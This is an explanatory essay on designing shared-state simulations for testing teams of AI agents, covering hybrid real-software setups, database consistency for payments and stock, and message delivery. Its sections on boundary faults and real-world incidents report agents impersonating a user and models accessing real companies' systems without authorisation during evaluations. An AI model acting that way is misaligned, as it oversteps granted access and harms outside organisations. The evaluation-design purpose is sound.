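A test should run real software for the things its agents share if the tester can install that software and the agents will use it heavily. The trading company could keep its price list on a real file server, its stock and ledger in a real database, and its messages on real mail and chat servers. The tester then only has to simulate the outside world, such as the customers, suppliers and bank. This hybrid design prevents many contradictions inside the company. Most of the remaining faults occur at the boundary, where an action in the real software should change something in the simulated part.

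### Which agreement comes free

In a hybrid, the applications' own records are the world-state store for everything inside the company. The tester doesn't have to program file locks, permissions, search indexing or timestamps, because the file server already provides them. For example, it applies its usual locks when two agents edit the price list, and it hides the manager's folder from the warehouse agent.

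The test installation still has to resemble the deployed one. If a company's live database runs on several servers and the tester installs it on one machine, agents will never see the outdated reads they would encounter in deployment.

Separate applications don't automatically agree with each other. If the stock and the ledger are in different programs, neither program checks that every shipment has an invoice, so it helps to choose one program that covers both. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), for example, tested agents on ERPNext, a real business system of this kind, and checked the results against the platform's own records.

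Real software also doesn't check whether documents agree. A file server will store a contract for 60 units next to an email that mentions 50. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmless-looking requests with risky consequences, matches related facts across services, so that a customer's email might refer to a stored contract and a pricing decision in chat. People and models then reviewed each candidate task for coherence.

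### Simulated companies on real servers

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a small software firm using four real programs: GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for task tracking and RocketChat for messages. Language models play the agent's colleagues, and the agent writes to them over RocketChat.

In one task, an agent couldn't find the right person in the chat, so it renamed another user to that person's name. If several agents shared the chat server, they would all see the new name. But the model playing the renamed colleague would still have the old profile, and might sign a message with the old name. A tester could prevent this by linking each profile to a permanent account number and giving the model the current display name.

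Later projects reused much of this design. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) built on the same four services. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) kept three of them and added a customer database. Its grading programs read from the same services as the agent, so both work from the same records. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) combines a real desktop with self-hosted web services and simulated users, and can change the task while the agent is working.

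Other builders imitate the applications. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in Xu and colleagues' comparison, offers everyday apps that agents use through programming interfaces. Meta's Agents Research Environments, the platform presented in *ARE* (2025), accepts real and synthetic applications. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark on that platform, has 12 mobile apps. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists email, a calendar, contacts and a file system among them.

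Imitation is often the only choice for products a tester can't install. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a copy of the interface of Zendesk, a customer support system. Agents send the copy the same requests they would send to Zendesk and get results in the same format.

A model can also build the applications. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) studied whether coding agents would help malicious users. In most of its experiments, a language model made up the applications' responses, but in a trial with 30 tasks, another tool created databases, file servers and chat systems to suit each scenario. The paper doesn't explain how these applications keep their state, so it's unclear whether two agents would see the same records.

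*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reverses the hybrid arrangement. It simulates a town and keeps the town's state in a database, but gives the agents New York's live weather, real news and limited internet access. Nobody has to invent these outside events or make them consistent with each other. But the real news won't cover events in the simulated town, such as a fire at the town hall. Testers also can't repeat a run under the same conditions while the live feeds are on, so the platform lets them switch the feeds off.

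### Faults at the boundary

Suppose the buying agent emails an order to a supplier during a test that uses a real mail server. The server will try to deliver the message, so either the agent will get an error because the address doesn't exist, or a stranger who owns the address will receive the order. The tester therefore has to send all outgoing mail to a gateway, a program that passes it to the simulated supplier.

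The supplier's reply has to come back through the same mail server and appear in the right conversation. If the buying agent copied the accounts agent, a reply-all must reach both. The gateway must also save what the supplier promised, because the invoice and the carrier's delivery notice have to match it.

A payment has to reach more places. When the accounts agent pays the $1,000, the balance in the company's real ledger falls from $10,000 to $9,000. The simulated bank must show the same payment on its statement, and the supplier must receive it. If the payment never reaches the bank simulator, the accounts agent will find an extra $1,000 on the bank statement when it compares the statement with the ledger. If the payment reaches the bank but not the supplier, the company may get a reminder for an invoice it has already paid.

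The gateway can save each payment with a unique number and keep trying until both the bank and the supplier have recorded it. The number prevents a repeated attempt from becoming a second payment. A delay between the ledger and the statement isn't necessarily a fault, since real banks have such delays too.

When agents have read-only access to a live service, their changes don't appear on it. For example, the tester might let agents browse a real online marketplace but not post there. If the warehouse agent offers 20 surplus units for sale and then looks for its listing, the live site won't have it. The tester therefore needs a local layer that records the agents' changes and combines them with the live results whenever an agent reads the site.

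This layer has to do more than return the new listing:

- All agents must share it, or the buying agent won't find the warehouse agent's listing.
- It must correct searches and totals. If the live site counts 340 listings, the agents should see 341.
- It needs a rule for conflicts with the live site. An agent might reserve the last pallet in the local layer just before a real customer buys it.
- Somebody has to respond. Real customers can't see the listing, so any buyers must be simulated ones.

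Combining the agents' changes with the live site gets harder as the agents make more of them. A saved copy of the marketplace is probably better for a test with many changes, although its prices and stock will stay fixed unless the tester simulates those too. *C-World* (2026), a system for creating test environments, has a mode in which agents call live services directly. The agents then see their own changes, but other users of those services see them too.

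### Tools that only seem to work

Some actions should never take effect outside the test. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a misaligned agent could leave a goal in its memory for a later, well-behaved agent to carry out. Its scenarios include deleting a company's only off-site backup and reporting an innocent customer for fraud. The harmful tools only logged the call and changed local state, but they appeared to work and gave no visible sign of being simulated.

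In that study, the agents worked one after another and the second inherited only the first one's memory, so only one agent had to find each set of local changes convincing. If the accounts agent at the trading company uses an inert tool to block a customer, the warehouse agent should see the block when it opens the customer's order, so the tool has to write to the shared store. The simulated customer should probably complain too.

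Das and colleagues also discarded runs in which an agent's private reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation. This rule discards more runs when there are several agents, because one suspicious agent is enough to disqualify a run. The remaining runs could also be unrepresentative, since they would include only agents that suspected nothing or whose reasoning didn't reveal their suspicion.

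### When agents reach the real world

The boundary also has to stop agents from affecting real people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, the fictional target company shared its name with a real company's website.

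At first, Anthropic considered this mainly an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers showed Claude Mythos 5 the responses from its incident one at a time, without context, it judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

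The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm. It isn't sure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed they were in a test.

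These incidents also connected runs that should have been separate, because the real internet becomes shared state that the tester can't reset once agents can write to it. AISI found that one agent had left messages and accounts online, which later agents discovered and reused. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created.

A tester therefore can't rely on agents to recognise the boundary. Song and Qi ran one set of agents in containers that could connect only to the companies providing the language models, and enforced this separately by network address and host name. A hybrid test needs similar limits on its applications, because a mail server can contact outsiders on an agent's behalf. The tester should also check that no real company uses the fictional names, and could register the web addresses to keep it that way.

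Clear limits in the instructions help as well, but less reliably. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model accessed the real company's site in 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when a notice on the site prohibited access, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited it. But with Mythos 5, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, and in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In the trading company, the tester could present such limits as an ordinary company policy on outside systems, so that they don't reveal that it is a test.

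### What real software costs

In 2024, Xu and colleagues needed 20 people and about 3,000 hours to set up a simulated company with 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. Much of this time went into writing and checking tasks, which a test with imitation software would also require. Coding agents could probably do a large part of the work now.

Every run also has to start from the same state, so the tester must reset all the applications together. If the tester restores the order database but not its search index, a search can return orders that no longer exist. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) gives each run its own copy of the simulated company and reads the records back from every application before the test begins, a check that would also work for real software.

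A fresh installation contains signs that it is new, such as staff accounts that may all date from the same minute or order numbers that may start at 1. In the simulated company that Xu and colleagues built, ownCloud showed a welcome window, and one type of agent got stuck because it couldn't close the window.

Such traces also occur in real companies. In the fourth incident Anthropic investigated, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a group of machines had started at the same time. It concluded the machines were probably a freshly deployed exercise, but they belonged to an outside organisation.

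A new installation's empty history is harder to explain, because a real trading company has old orders, former employees and half-finished drafts. Employees in the simulated organisation in Microsoft's *AutoBuddy* study have a dated job history that determines their access rights. But if a tester loads five years of orders through an application's normal interface, the software may give them all the date of the import. To avoid this, the tester can set the server's clock back while loading the records, or edit the dates in the database and every log that repeats them.

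*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used imitation servers for some of its scenarios, partly because they let the testers choose the timestamps. The servers also removed the risk of irreversible real-world actions. An imitation like this is probably enough for a short test in which agents look up a few records. Real software is worth the extra work when several agents spend days searching and editing the same files, because an imitation would have to reproduce far more of the original's behaviour. A tester can also combine the two, as OpenAI did when it gave its tool simulator a copy of the real code.

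## How are money, stock and quotas conserved?

A test conserves money, stock and quotas if its software checks and changes each total in a single step, so no other agent can act in between. AI agents may think for minutes before they spend, so they also need a way to reserve money or goods.

Suppose the trading company's buying agent and accounts agent both read a balance of $10,000. The buying agent orders goods for $6,000, and the accounts agent pays a tax bill of $6,000. For each payment, the software subtracts $6,000 from the balance that agent read and saves the result. Both payments succeed and the balance ends at $4,000, although the payments total $12,000.

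Each agent sees a plausible result, since $10,000 minus $6,000 is $4,000. The accounts agent finds the fault when it adds up the receipts. They show that the company paid out $12,000 from an account that held $10,000 and still has $4,000 in it, which is $6,000 too much. A real bank would have refused the second payment or let the account go $2,000 overdrawn, so the two receipts together are a strong cue that the bank is simulated.

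Khan (2026) produced the same failure with live models in *Token Budgets*. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units for calls to a language model. The program checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards, so all three agents passed the check before any cost was recorded, and together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials. When the program reserved the estimated cost in one locked step and refunded the unused part, the agents never overspent. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but can't show how often it occurs in practice. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns by agents in real use, with various causes.

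### Lost updates and write skew

The double payment is a lost update. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines a lost update as one transaction reading a value, another changing it, and the first then overwriting the change with a result based on the old value.

They also describe write skew, in which two transactions change different records, so neither overwrites the other, but together they break a rule. Suppose the trading company keeps $5,000 in each of two accounts, and the bank lets either go negative as long as the total doesn't. The buying agent pays $8,000 from one account while the accounts agent pays $8,000 from the other. Either payment alone would leave a total of $2,000, but together they leave the company at −$6,000.

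A third problem affects limits on the total across a list of records. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, a set of tasks may take at most eight hours. Two transactions each read a total of seven hours and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. A daily spending limit can fail in the same way if the software calculates the day's spending by adding up a list of payments.

A database's isolation level determines which of these failures can happen:

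| Isolation level | Lost update | Write skew | Limit on a list exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed: transactions see only data that others have finished saving | possible | possible | possible |
| Snapshot isolation: each transaction reads the data as it was at the start, and if two change the same record, the first to finish wins | no | possible | possible |
| Repeatable read: each transaction locks the records it has read | no | no | possible |
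| Serializable: the results match some order of whole transactions | no | no | no |

The widely used database PostgreSQL defaults to read committed, according to notes for Postmodern (2021), a programming library that works with it. A builder who keeps this default can therefore get lost updates. The names of the levels can also mislead, since PostgreSQL's "repeatable read" level behaves like snapshot isolation and allows write skew.

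Even a serializable database protects only what happens within a transaction. If an agent reads the balance in one tool call and writes a new balance in another, the database treats these as two separate transactions and accepts both. The payment tool should therefore subtract the $6,000 itself instead of letting the agent set a new balance.

### Remedies for the double payment

A double-entry ledger records every payment as two entries that cancel out, such as −$6,000 for the company and +$6,000 for the recipient. The software calculates each balance by adding up the entries, so it never overwrites one. If both agents pay, the ledger contains both payments and the total amount of money stays the same, but the company has overspent and its balance is −$2,000.

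An atomic conditional update prevents agents from overspending a shared account. It checks the balance and subtracts the money in one indivisible step, such as "subtract $6,000 if the balance is at least $6,000". If two agents each try to pay $6,000 from a balance of $10,000, the first payment lowers the balance to $4,000 and the second fails, so the second agent gets the bank's usual message about insufficient funds. The condition should match the real account's terms, so with an agreed overdraft of $5,000, both payments should go through.

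Rules that span several records, such as a limit on the combined balance of two accounts, need a serializable transaction. The payment tool reads both balances and makes the payment within one transaction, and if two payments conflict, the database cancels one. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* says that applications must be prepared to retry when this happens. The tool can retry in milliseconds without involving the agent, but it must recheck the total each time.

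If the software checks the balance only at the moment of payment, an agent could read a balance of $10,000, negotiate with a supplier for ten minutes, and then find that a colleague has spent the money. To prevent this, the agent can reserve $6,000 before it negotiates, so that its colleagues see only $4,000 available. If the final price is $5,700, the software pays that amount and releases the other $300.

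Agents can crash or forget their reservations, so each reservation should expire, for example after 30 minutes of simulated time. A payment that arrives after that has to pass the balance check again. The software must test for expiry and make the payment in one step. Otherwise, it could release the money to another agent and still make the original payment.

A program that reserves too much for each call can reject work that the company's budget would cover. Khan's locked version reserved 31 units for each call, although a call used only 23. With a budget of 60, only one of the three agents could make its call, even though two calls would have used 46.

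### The escrow method

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) shows how to keep reservations safe when many are open at once. In one example, a clerk quotes a price by phone and waits while the customer decides. An ordinary lock on the stock record would block every other sale of that item during the call. The escrow method sets aside only the quantity the customer wants, and tracks the lowest and highest stock that could result from the orders still open.

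O'Neil's worked example happens to start with 100 units, like the trading company:

| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Order A sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Order B asks for 50, on condition that 20 remain | refused | refused |
| Order B sets aside 20, on condition that 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| Order A asks for 20 more | refused | refused |
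| Return C announces 30 units coming back | 30 | 130 |
| Order A goes through | 30 | 80 |
| Order B falls through | 50 | 80 |
| Return C arrives | 80 | 80 |

A request succeeds only if every condition would still hold no matter which open orders go through. Order A's second request failed because it would have lowered the minimum possible stock to 10, breaking the condition the system had accepted for order B. The maximum possible stock matters for returns, because a warehouse has limited space.

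The system answers every request immediately, so agents can't end up waiting for each other. But it refuses some orders that it could have filled if another customer had dropped out. O'Neil expected this to matter rarely, because a business usually has either plenty of an item or none. It will matter more in a test that makes goods scarce on purpose, such as one where a customer wants 90 of 100 units.

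### Which rules need coordination?

Some rules hold even if several copies of the data accept changes independently. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) call their exact criterion for this invariant confluence. Suppose two copies start from the same state and each accepts any changes that keep its own data valid. If merging the copies always gives a valid result, the changes are invariant confluent. Bailis and colleagues proved that a system can then keep the rule without coordination, while still answering every request and bringing the copies back together. If the criterion fails, no system can do all of this.

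With a balance of $10,000 and a rule against overdrafts, each copy can accept a payment of $6,000 and still show $4,000. The merged balance is −$2,000, so payments need coordination. Deposits don't, because adding money can never push a balance below zero. The same reasoning sorts the trading company's other rules:

| Rule | Change | Needs coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| The balance equals the sum of the ledger entries | Any payment or deposit | no |
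| Order numbers are unique | The system picks any free number | no |
| Order numbers are unique | An agent picks a specific number | yes |
| Order numbers run in sequence | New order | yes |
| Every order names an existing supplier | New order | no |
| Every order names an existing supplier | Deleting a supplier | yes |

The answers hold only if merging keeps every change. If the system kept only the most recent balance, it would lose deposits too. The entries for a payment must also appear together, or an agent could see only half of it.

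Bailis and colleagues applied the criterion to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve rules need no coordination. The other two do, because they require order numbers to run in sequence. A tester running several simulators in parallel could use this kind of analysis to decide which operations must go through the shared store. If the real company's order numbers don't run in sequence, each simulator could assign them from its own range. Every payment would still have to go through the shared store.

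### Agents that think for minutes

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of agent teams are concurrency problems. A tool call takes milliseconds, but a model can think for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it, which gives other agents time to change it. These delays also make the usual remedies inefficient. If an agent holds a lock while it thinks, other agents have to wait, and if the software rejects the agent's work at the end, minutes of reasoning are wasted.

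Lyu and colleagues measured these drawbacks on ten pairs of tasks, five from simulated office work and five from repairs to a live cluster. The original tasks never competed for the same data, so the researchers wrote a second task to compete with each one. They ran every pair ten times under each method. With locks, the agents got stuck waiting for each other 0.81 times per trial and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other. When the software instead let both agents work freely and restarted one after a conflict, they ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

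Their own system, CoAgent, relies on the agents to repair their work:

1. It ranks the agents at the start. The result should match what would have happened if they had worked one after another in that order.
2. All agents then work at once. Each tool declares what it reads and writes.
3. If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected part.
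4. If two changes happen in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them, using a reversal that each tool prepares in advance.

CoAgent finished the tasks 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Its results were correct about 5% less often, because in five of 100 trials an agent misjudged a notification. In the earlier case of the faulty trial copy, the notified agent corrected one field and kept the rest of its work.

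CoAgent helps less with payments because it cannot undo them. It blocks any irreversible action until all higher-ranked agents have finished. If the buying agent ranks first, the accounts agent must wait for it to finish before paying the tax bill, and by then the accounts agent has been notified that the balance is $4,000. This prevents the double payment, but a company whose agents mostly pay bills would gain little speed. Lyu and colleagues also tested only pairs of agents on tasks designed to conflict, so the gains could be quite different for larger groups doing ordinary work.

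A test should send such notifications, and recheck the other facts behind a purchase, only if the deployed system does. In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu (2026) describe a supply-chain agent that reads the inventory, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it orders. While the agent is deciding, the supplier could lose the certificate or the manager could withdraw the approval, and checking the balance would not reveal either change. Their prototype checks all four again when it saves the order. It blocked every fault introduced in a suite of 28 test histories and added about 3 milliseconds per order.

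He and Yu also warn that an agent may note "order placed" before the database confirms the order. If the order then fails, the agent may tell other agents about a purchase that doesn't exist. This is the agent's mistake if the tool reported the order as pending, but the simulator's if the tool reported success. If the software saves a receipt together with the order, the agent can check whether the order went through and retry without ordering twice.

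### Money and goods that cross the boundary

Money that leaves the company has to arrive somewhere. The simplest approach is to give every outsider an account in the same ledger, including suppliers, customers, the tax office and the bank. The total across all accounts then stays constant, and refunds, fees and interest become ordinary transfers:

- A refund moves money back from the supplier's account. It should refer to the original payment, so that two agents who both complain about the same broken goods don't each get the full amount back.
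- Goods on the road need an account of their own. When a supplier ships 50 units, they move from the supplier to "in transit", and on arrival from there to the warehouse. Broken units go to "written off".
- Interest comes from the bank's account. At 3% a year, $10,000 earns $24.66 in 30 days. The software should calculate and round this once, so that the statement and the ledger can't differ by a cent.
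- Rate limits work like stock that refills with time. If a supplier's website allows the company 100 requests an hour, the three agents must draw on one counter. With a separate counter for each agent, they could make 300. If the real website counts each user separately, though, 300 is correct.

A language model may describe a balance but should never calculate one, because Liu and colleagues found that models often get such updates wrong. A model that plays a supplier can decide to offer a 5% discount, within the tester's limits. Ordinary software then works out the price, saves it and inserts it into the supplier's email. This rule applies only to the simulator. If the accounts agent adds up its receipts wrongly, nobody should correct the mistake, because it is part of what the test measures.

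### Checking every rule after every step

An audit program can check the company's invariants each time something changes:

- All ledger entries add up to zero.
- Each balance equals the opening balance plus the entries since then.
- No balance is below the limit that the bank allows.
- The stock on hand equals the opening stock plus arrivals, minus shipments and write-offs.
- Open reservations don't exceed the money or stock available.
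- Every shipment has exactly one invoice, and every refund is at most as large as the payment it refers to.
- No quota is over its limit.

An audit finds only violations of the rules it checks. After the double payment, the balance of $4,000 would pass a check for overdrafts. To find the fault, the audit must also compare the balance with the payments, since $10,000 minus $12,000 in payments isn't $4,000. Bailis and colleagues likewise caution that their method protects only the rules that somebody has specified.

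The audit must not read the data halfway through a change. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a $40 transfer between two accounts that hold $50 each. A program that reads both accounts after the money has left the first and before it reaches the second finds a total of $60, and would wrongly report a loss. The audit should therefore be part of the validation step described earlier, after the last change and before the software saves anything.

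Some lost updates don't change any total, such as when two agents edit the same delivery address. A separate check of the log can find these. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a race that a program can recognise without understanding the content. Two agents read the same version of a record, the first saves a change based on it, and the second then does the same without rereading the record.

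## How are messages and notifications kept consistent?

A test can keep its messages consistent by storing each one once and deriving every mailbox, thread and notification from those records. Most of the difficulty is in handling exceptions, because recipients of the same message often shouldn't see exactly the same thing.

### What one message becomes

Suppose the buying agent writes to the warehouse and accounts agents: "A customer wants 90 units today. Can we ship them?" In a real mail or chat system, this message leaves traces in many places, and a simulator can get any of them wrong:

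| Trace | A possible contradiction |
|---|---|
| Sender's copy | The buying agent's sent folder says 90 units, but the warehouse agent's inbox says 60 |
| Recipients' copies | Both names are at the top, but only one mailbox has the message |
| Position in a thread | The accounts agent finds it under last week's invoices |
| Identifier | A reply points to a message that doesn't exist |
| Timestamps | A copy arrives before the buying agent sends it |
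| Read marks | The message shows as read by everyone before the accounts agent opens it |
| Notification | It announces a message that isn't in the mailbox |
| Search entry | A search for "90 units" finds nothing |
| Quoted text | The warehouse agent's reply quotes the question as "80 units" |

A few of these inconsistencies also happen in real systems. For example, a search index can lag a few seconds behind the mailbox. But a real mail server doesn't change the number of units in a message while delivering it.

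A message needs a separate read mark for each reader, since the warehouse agent may open it an hour before the accounts agent does. In sample data from *EnvScaler* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for agents, each message has one sender, one receiver, a delivery status and a read status. That suits a text message between two people, but a channel post with three readers needs three read marks.

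### One record or many inboxes

If three agents each send 20 messages to both colleagues, the company has 60 messages but 180 copies, counting those in the sent folders. If a separate model session handled each inbox, these copies would be hard to keep consistent, as stock figures are. With one stored record per message, the software only has to determine which of the 60 records each agent may see.

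*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) simulates Messenger, Gmail and Facebook. Roughly speaking, each app keeps all successfully sent messages in one database, and when an agent sends a message, the app returns a success code to the sender and notifies the recipient.

These agents are inactive until a new message or task activates them, so notifications matter more for them than they would for a person. If the notification of a buying agent's message to a warehouse agent gets lost, the warehouse agent never wakes up, and the buying agent may conclude that it is being ignored. The software should save the message before it sends the notification, or the agent could wake up and find an empty inbox. It should also include the message's identifier in the notification, so that a repeated notification doesn't lead to a second reply.

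*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), which tests one agent, kept the original mailbox fixed and recorded the agent's actions in a separate log. This protects the starting data and makes grading easy, but the agent still reads messages from the original mailbox. If it looks for an email it has sent, it may not find it and might reasonably send it again. This design would not work in the trading company, because the warehouse agent would never receive the buying agent's question.

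Chen and colleagues grade their agent by comparing the workspace before and after each task, and count an email only if it reached the recipients' mailboxes. A tester could check delivery the same way for every message in a shared world, including ungraded ones.

### Who sees which part

When an email includes a blind copy, the sender and recipients should see different address lists. For example, suppose the buying agent emails a supplier and blind-copies the accounts agent. The buying agent's sent copy shows both addresses, while the supplier's copy shows only its own. The accounts agent receives the message even though its address isn't on it. It won't get the supplier's reply if the supplier replies to all, but if it replies to all itself, the supplier will learn that it was copied. The store therefore needs a delivery list separate from the visible list of recipients, and any model that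 plays the supplier should receive only the visible list.

How much of a conversation a late joiner can see depends on the application. A new member of a Slack channel can usually read the old posts but got no notifications for them. Someone added to an email thread sees only the earlier messages quoted in the latest one. Some group chats show nothing from before the person joined. The store can handle all of these cases if it records when each member joined and left, and applies the rule of the application it imitates.

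Edits are harder, because an edit should change only some copies of a message. An edited chat post changes for everyone who opens the channel, but the notification on a phone, a quotation in a reply and the text already in an agent's context keep the old wording. An email can't normally change once it has reached another company's server.

Taraz and colleagues describe a run in which Alice's agent posted that Alice had never done a staged rollout (a gradual release of new software), when she had done two. The agent noticed its mistake and considered editing the post, but left it. A colleague's agent later quoted the claim, and another repeated it in a report to its employee. If Alice's agent had edited the post after that, the quotation and the report would still have been wrong, and the simulator should not have corrected them. The store should keep every version of a message with the time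 of each change. One of the judging models in the study received each edit and deletion as a separate entry for the time it happened.

A forwarded thread is a copy too, so later edits don't reach it. Its recipient can also see earlier messages that weren't addressed to them. The software should copy the quoted text from the version that the forwarding agent could see. If an agent retypes a quotation and gets it wrong, the software should leave the error in, because it is part of the agent's behaviour.

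Finally, a success code for an email means only that the sender's own server accepted it. If the buying agent mistypes the supplier's address, a failure notice may arrive seconds or days later. The email stays in the agent's sent folder, and colleagues copied on it still receive it. A simulator that silently accepts every address would leave the buying agent waiting for a reply that can't come, while one that immediately rejects every bad address would reveal the mistake sooner than real email might.

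### When a reply arrives before its question

Suppose the buying agent asks a question and the warehouse agent replies to everyone, "No, not before Monday." The accounts agent receives this reply before the question. It had just asked the warehouse agent whether it could pay the carrier today, so it takes the "no" as the answer to its own question and holds back the payment. This mistake happens even though no message is false and all three mailboxes will match in a minute.

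Causal delivery prevents this by applying causal consistency to messages, so that no agent receives a message before one that could have influenced it. A message can influence a later one if the same agent sent both, if an agent received the first before writing the second, or if a chain of such steps connects them.

One method attaches three counters to each message, for the number of messages from the buying, warehouse and accounts agents that lie behind it, including itself:

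1. The buying agent's question carries (1, 0, 0).
2. The warehouse agent has received the question, so its answer carries (1, 1, 0).
3. The answer reaches the accounts agent, whose own count is still (0, 0, 0). The first counter shows that a message from the buying agent is missing, so the software holds the answer back.
4. The question arrives, and the accounts agent's count becomes (1, 0, 0). The software now delivers the answer.

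This works if every message goes to everybody. With private mail, the accounts agent's software could wait forever for a message sent only to others, so it should count only messages addressed to that agent. An easier way is to have a shared store put each message into all mailboxes in one step, so that nobody can answer a question before everyone has it.

Agents may still read messages in the wrong order. In the workspace that Taraz and colleagues built, a new message starts a turn and reaches the agent as a raw event. If a question and its answer both arrive while the accounts agent is busy, the software should queue them in order, or the agent could read the answer before the question.

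Real email doesn't guarantee causal delivery, so a reply can arrive before the message it answers. Each copy of a message travels separately. A spam filter may hold one copy, and a server that can't reach the next server will keep retrying, sometimes for days. The reply normally carries the identifier of the original message, so the mail program can thread the two once both have arrived. People seldom notice because they take minutes or hours to answer, and the slow copy has usually arrived by then, but AI agents can answer in seconds. If 2% of copies arrive over a minute late and the warehouse agent always replies to all within ten seconds, the accounts agent will get the reply before the original in about 4 of 200 exchanges.

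Inside one company, where a single server often handles all the mail, a test can probably deliver everything in order. For outside mail, the tester could use the deployed system's logs to measure how often a reply arrives before the message it answers, and reproduce that rate in the test.

### A simulated Slack workspace

The workspace in *Trilemma*, from November 2026, is a useful example because its results depend on who can read what. Its Slack server offers 20 tools that mirror Slack's API. A second server provides the calendars, the task board, phone notifications and the time. Each of the five agents sees only what its employee could see and posts under that employee's name.

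The simulated morning starts at 8:55. Four team members hand their staffing decisions to their agents at 9:25, and the board opens at 9:30 and locks at 10:00. Two tasks each need a data scientist, and one of the tasks involves working with Bob. Both data scientists, Alice and Carol, have told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with him because he harassed them. Taraz and colleagues planted these messages before the run. The agents can find them, but the instructions in most versions forbid passing them on.

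Without instructions about confidentiality, 71% of Alice's and Carol's agents revealed the preference. With a moderate instruction, 29% did, and with a strict one, 1% did. These figures depend on the server's access rules. If Bob's agent could have opened Alice's private messages, the researchers couldn't have told whether an agent had revealed the preference or the server had exposed it.

Planting a message also doesn't ensure that an agent reads it. In 304 runs, Alice and Carol had already discussed Bob with each other. Their agents wrote to each other in 158 of these runs, but in 53 of those 158, at least one agent wrote without first opening the earlier conversation. Taraz and colleagues learned this from the order of the logged tool calls, which is better evidence than an unread mark in the interface.

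The result of an experiment can depend on when a message arrives. In the experiment on excuses, Alice's agent was supposed to receive two requests for four o'clock before it chose a task. If both arrived in time, it could use one to refuse the other. With the usual schedule, it often chose before the second request arrived, so the researchers started Bob's agent four minutes before Alice's.

The calendar fault described earlier, in which any query with the same start and end date returned an empty result, occurred in this experiment. The tool probably treated both dates as midnight and so searched a period of zero length.

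Taraz and colleagues kept only runs in which Bob's agent had proposed four o'clock. In the main version, they dropped 5 runs and ran more until each of seven models had 10 good runs. In the control version, where Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, they dropped 3 of 65 and didn't replace them. This is a sensible repair, and 8 runs are too few to explain the main result. Alice's agent explicitly cited the appointment as a reason in 28 of 70 runs, while in the control version Alice and Bob ended up on the task together every time. But the filter checked only Bob's agent, although the other agents also had calendars. A script that requests the same appointment by day, by week and by search would have found the fault before any agent ran into it.

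The researchers also had advanced models search the workspace's raw output for signs of a test, but some agents still attributed an odd author name or timestamp to the simulation.

### A social network where nobody else posts

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts them passes them on. In one experiment, they built Clawstagram, a local copy of the AI-agent social network Moltbook. Six agents filled it with posts and comments. A new agent then logged in and found a post designed to spread. If the agent saved the idea in its files, the researchers wiped its context, moved the site forward two hours, added some new posts, and let the agent log in again to see whether it would pass the idea on.

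No design that relied on persuasion alone reached a second agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues say the site differed from a real network in several ways. Few agents took part, and nobody else posted while the test agent was logged in. When it logged back in, it often recognised the names and may have thought that another post would reach nobody new. The six original agents had also written mostly about consciousness and similar themes, so the site's posts were much less varied than Moltbook's.

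Even if all the posts were consistent, the site would still seem deserted, because an agent that posts a question and refreshes the page ten times would never see a reply. Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless think that spreading an idea would be even harder on the real network. They searched posts from Moltbook and found several attempts to spread ideas but no clear success.

In the platform described in *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents read from and write to one database at the same time, so the feed updates during a run and an agent can come across a post that another wrote moments earlier. As a result, no two runs have the same feed. A tester who needs repeatable runs could instead write the background posts in advance and release them during the session.

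### Believable past and background traffic

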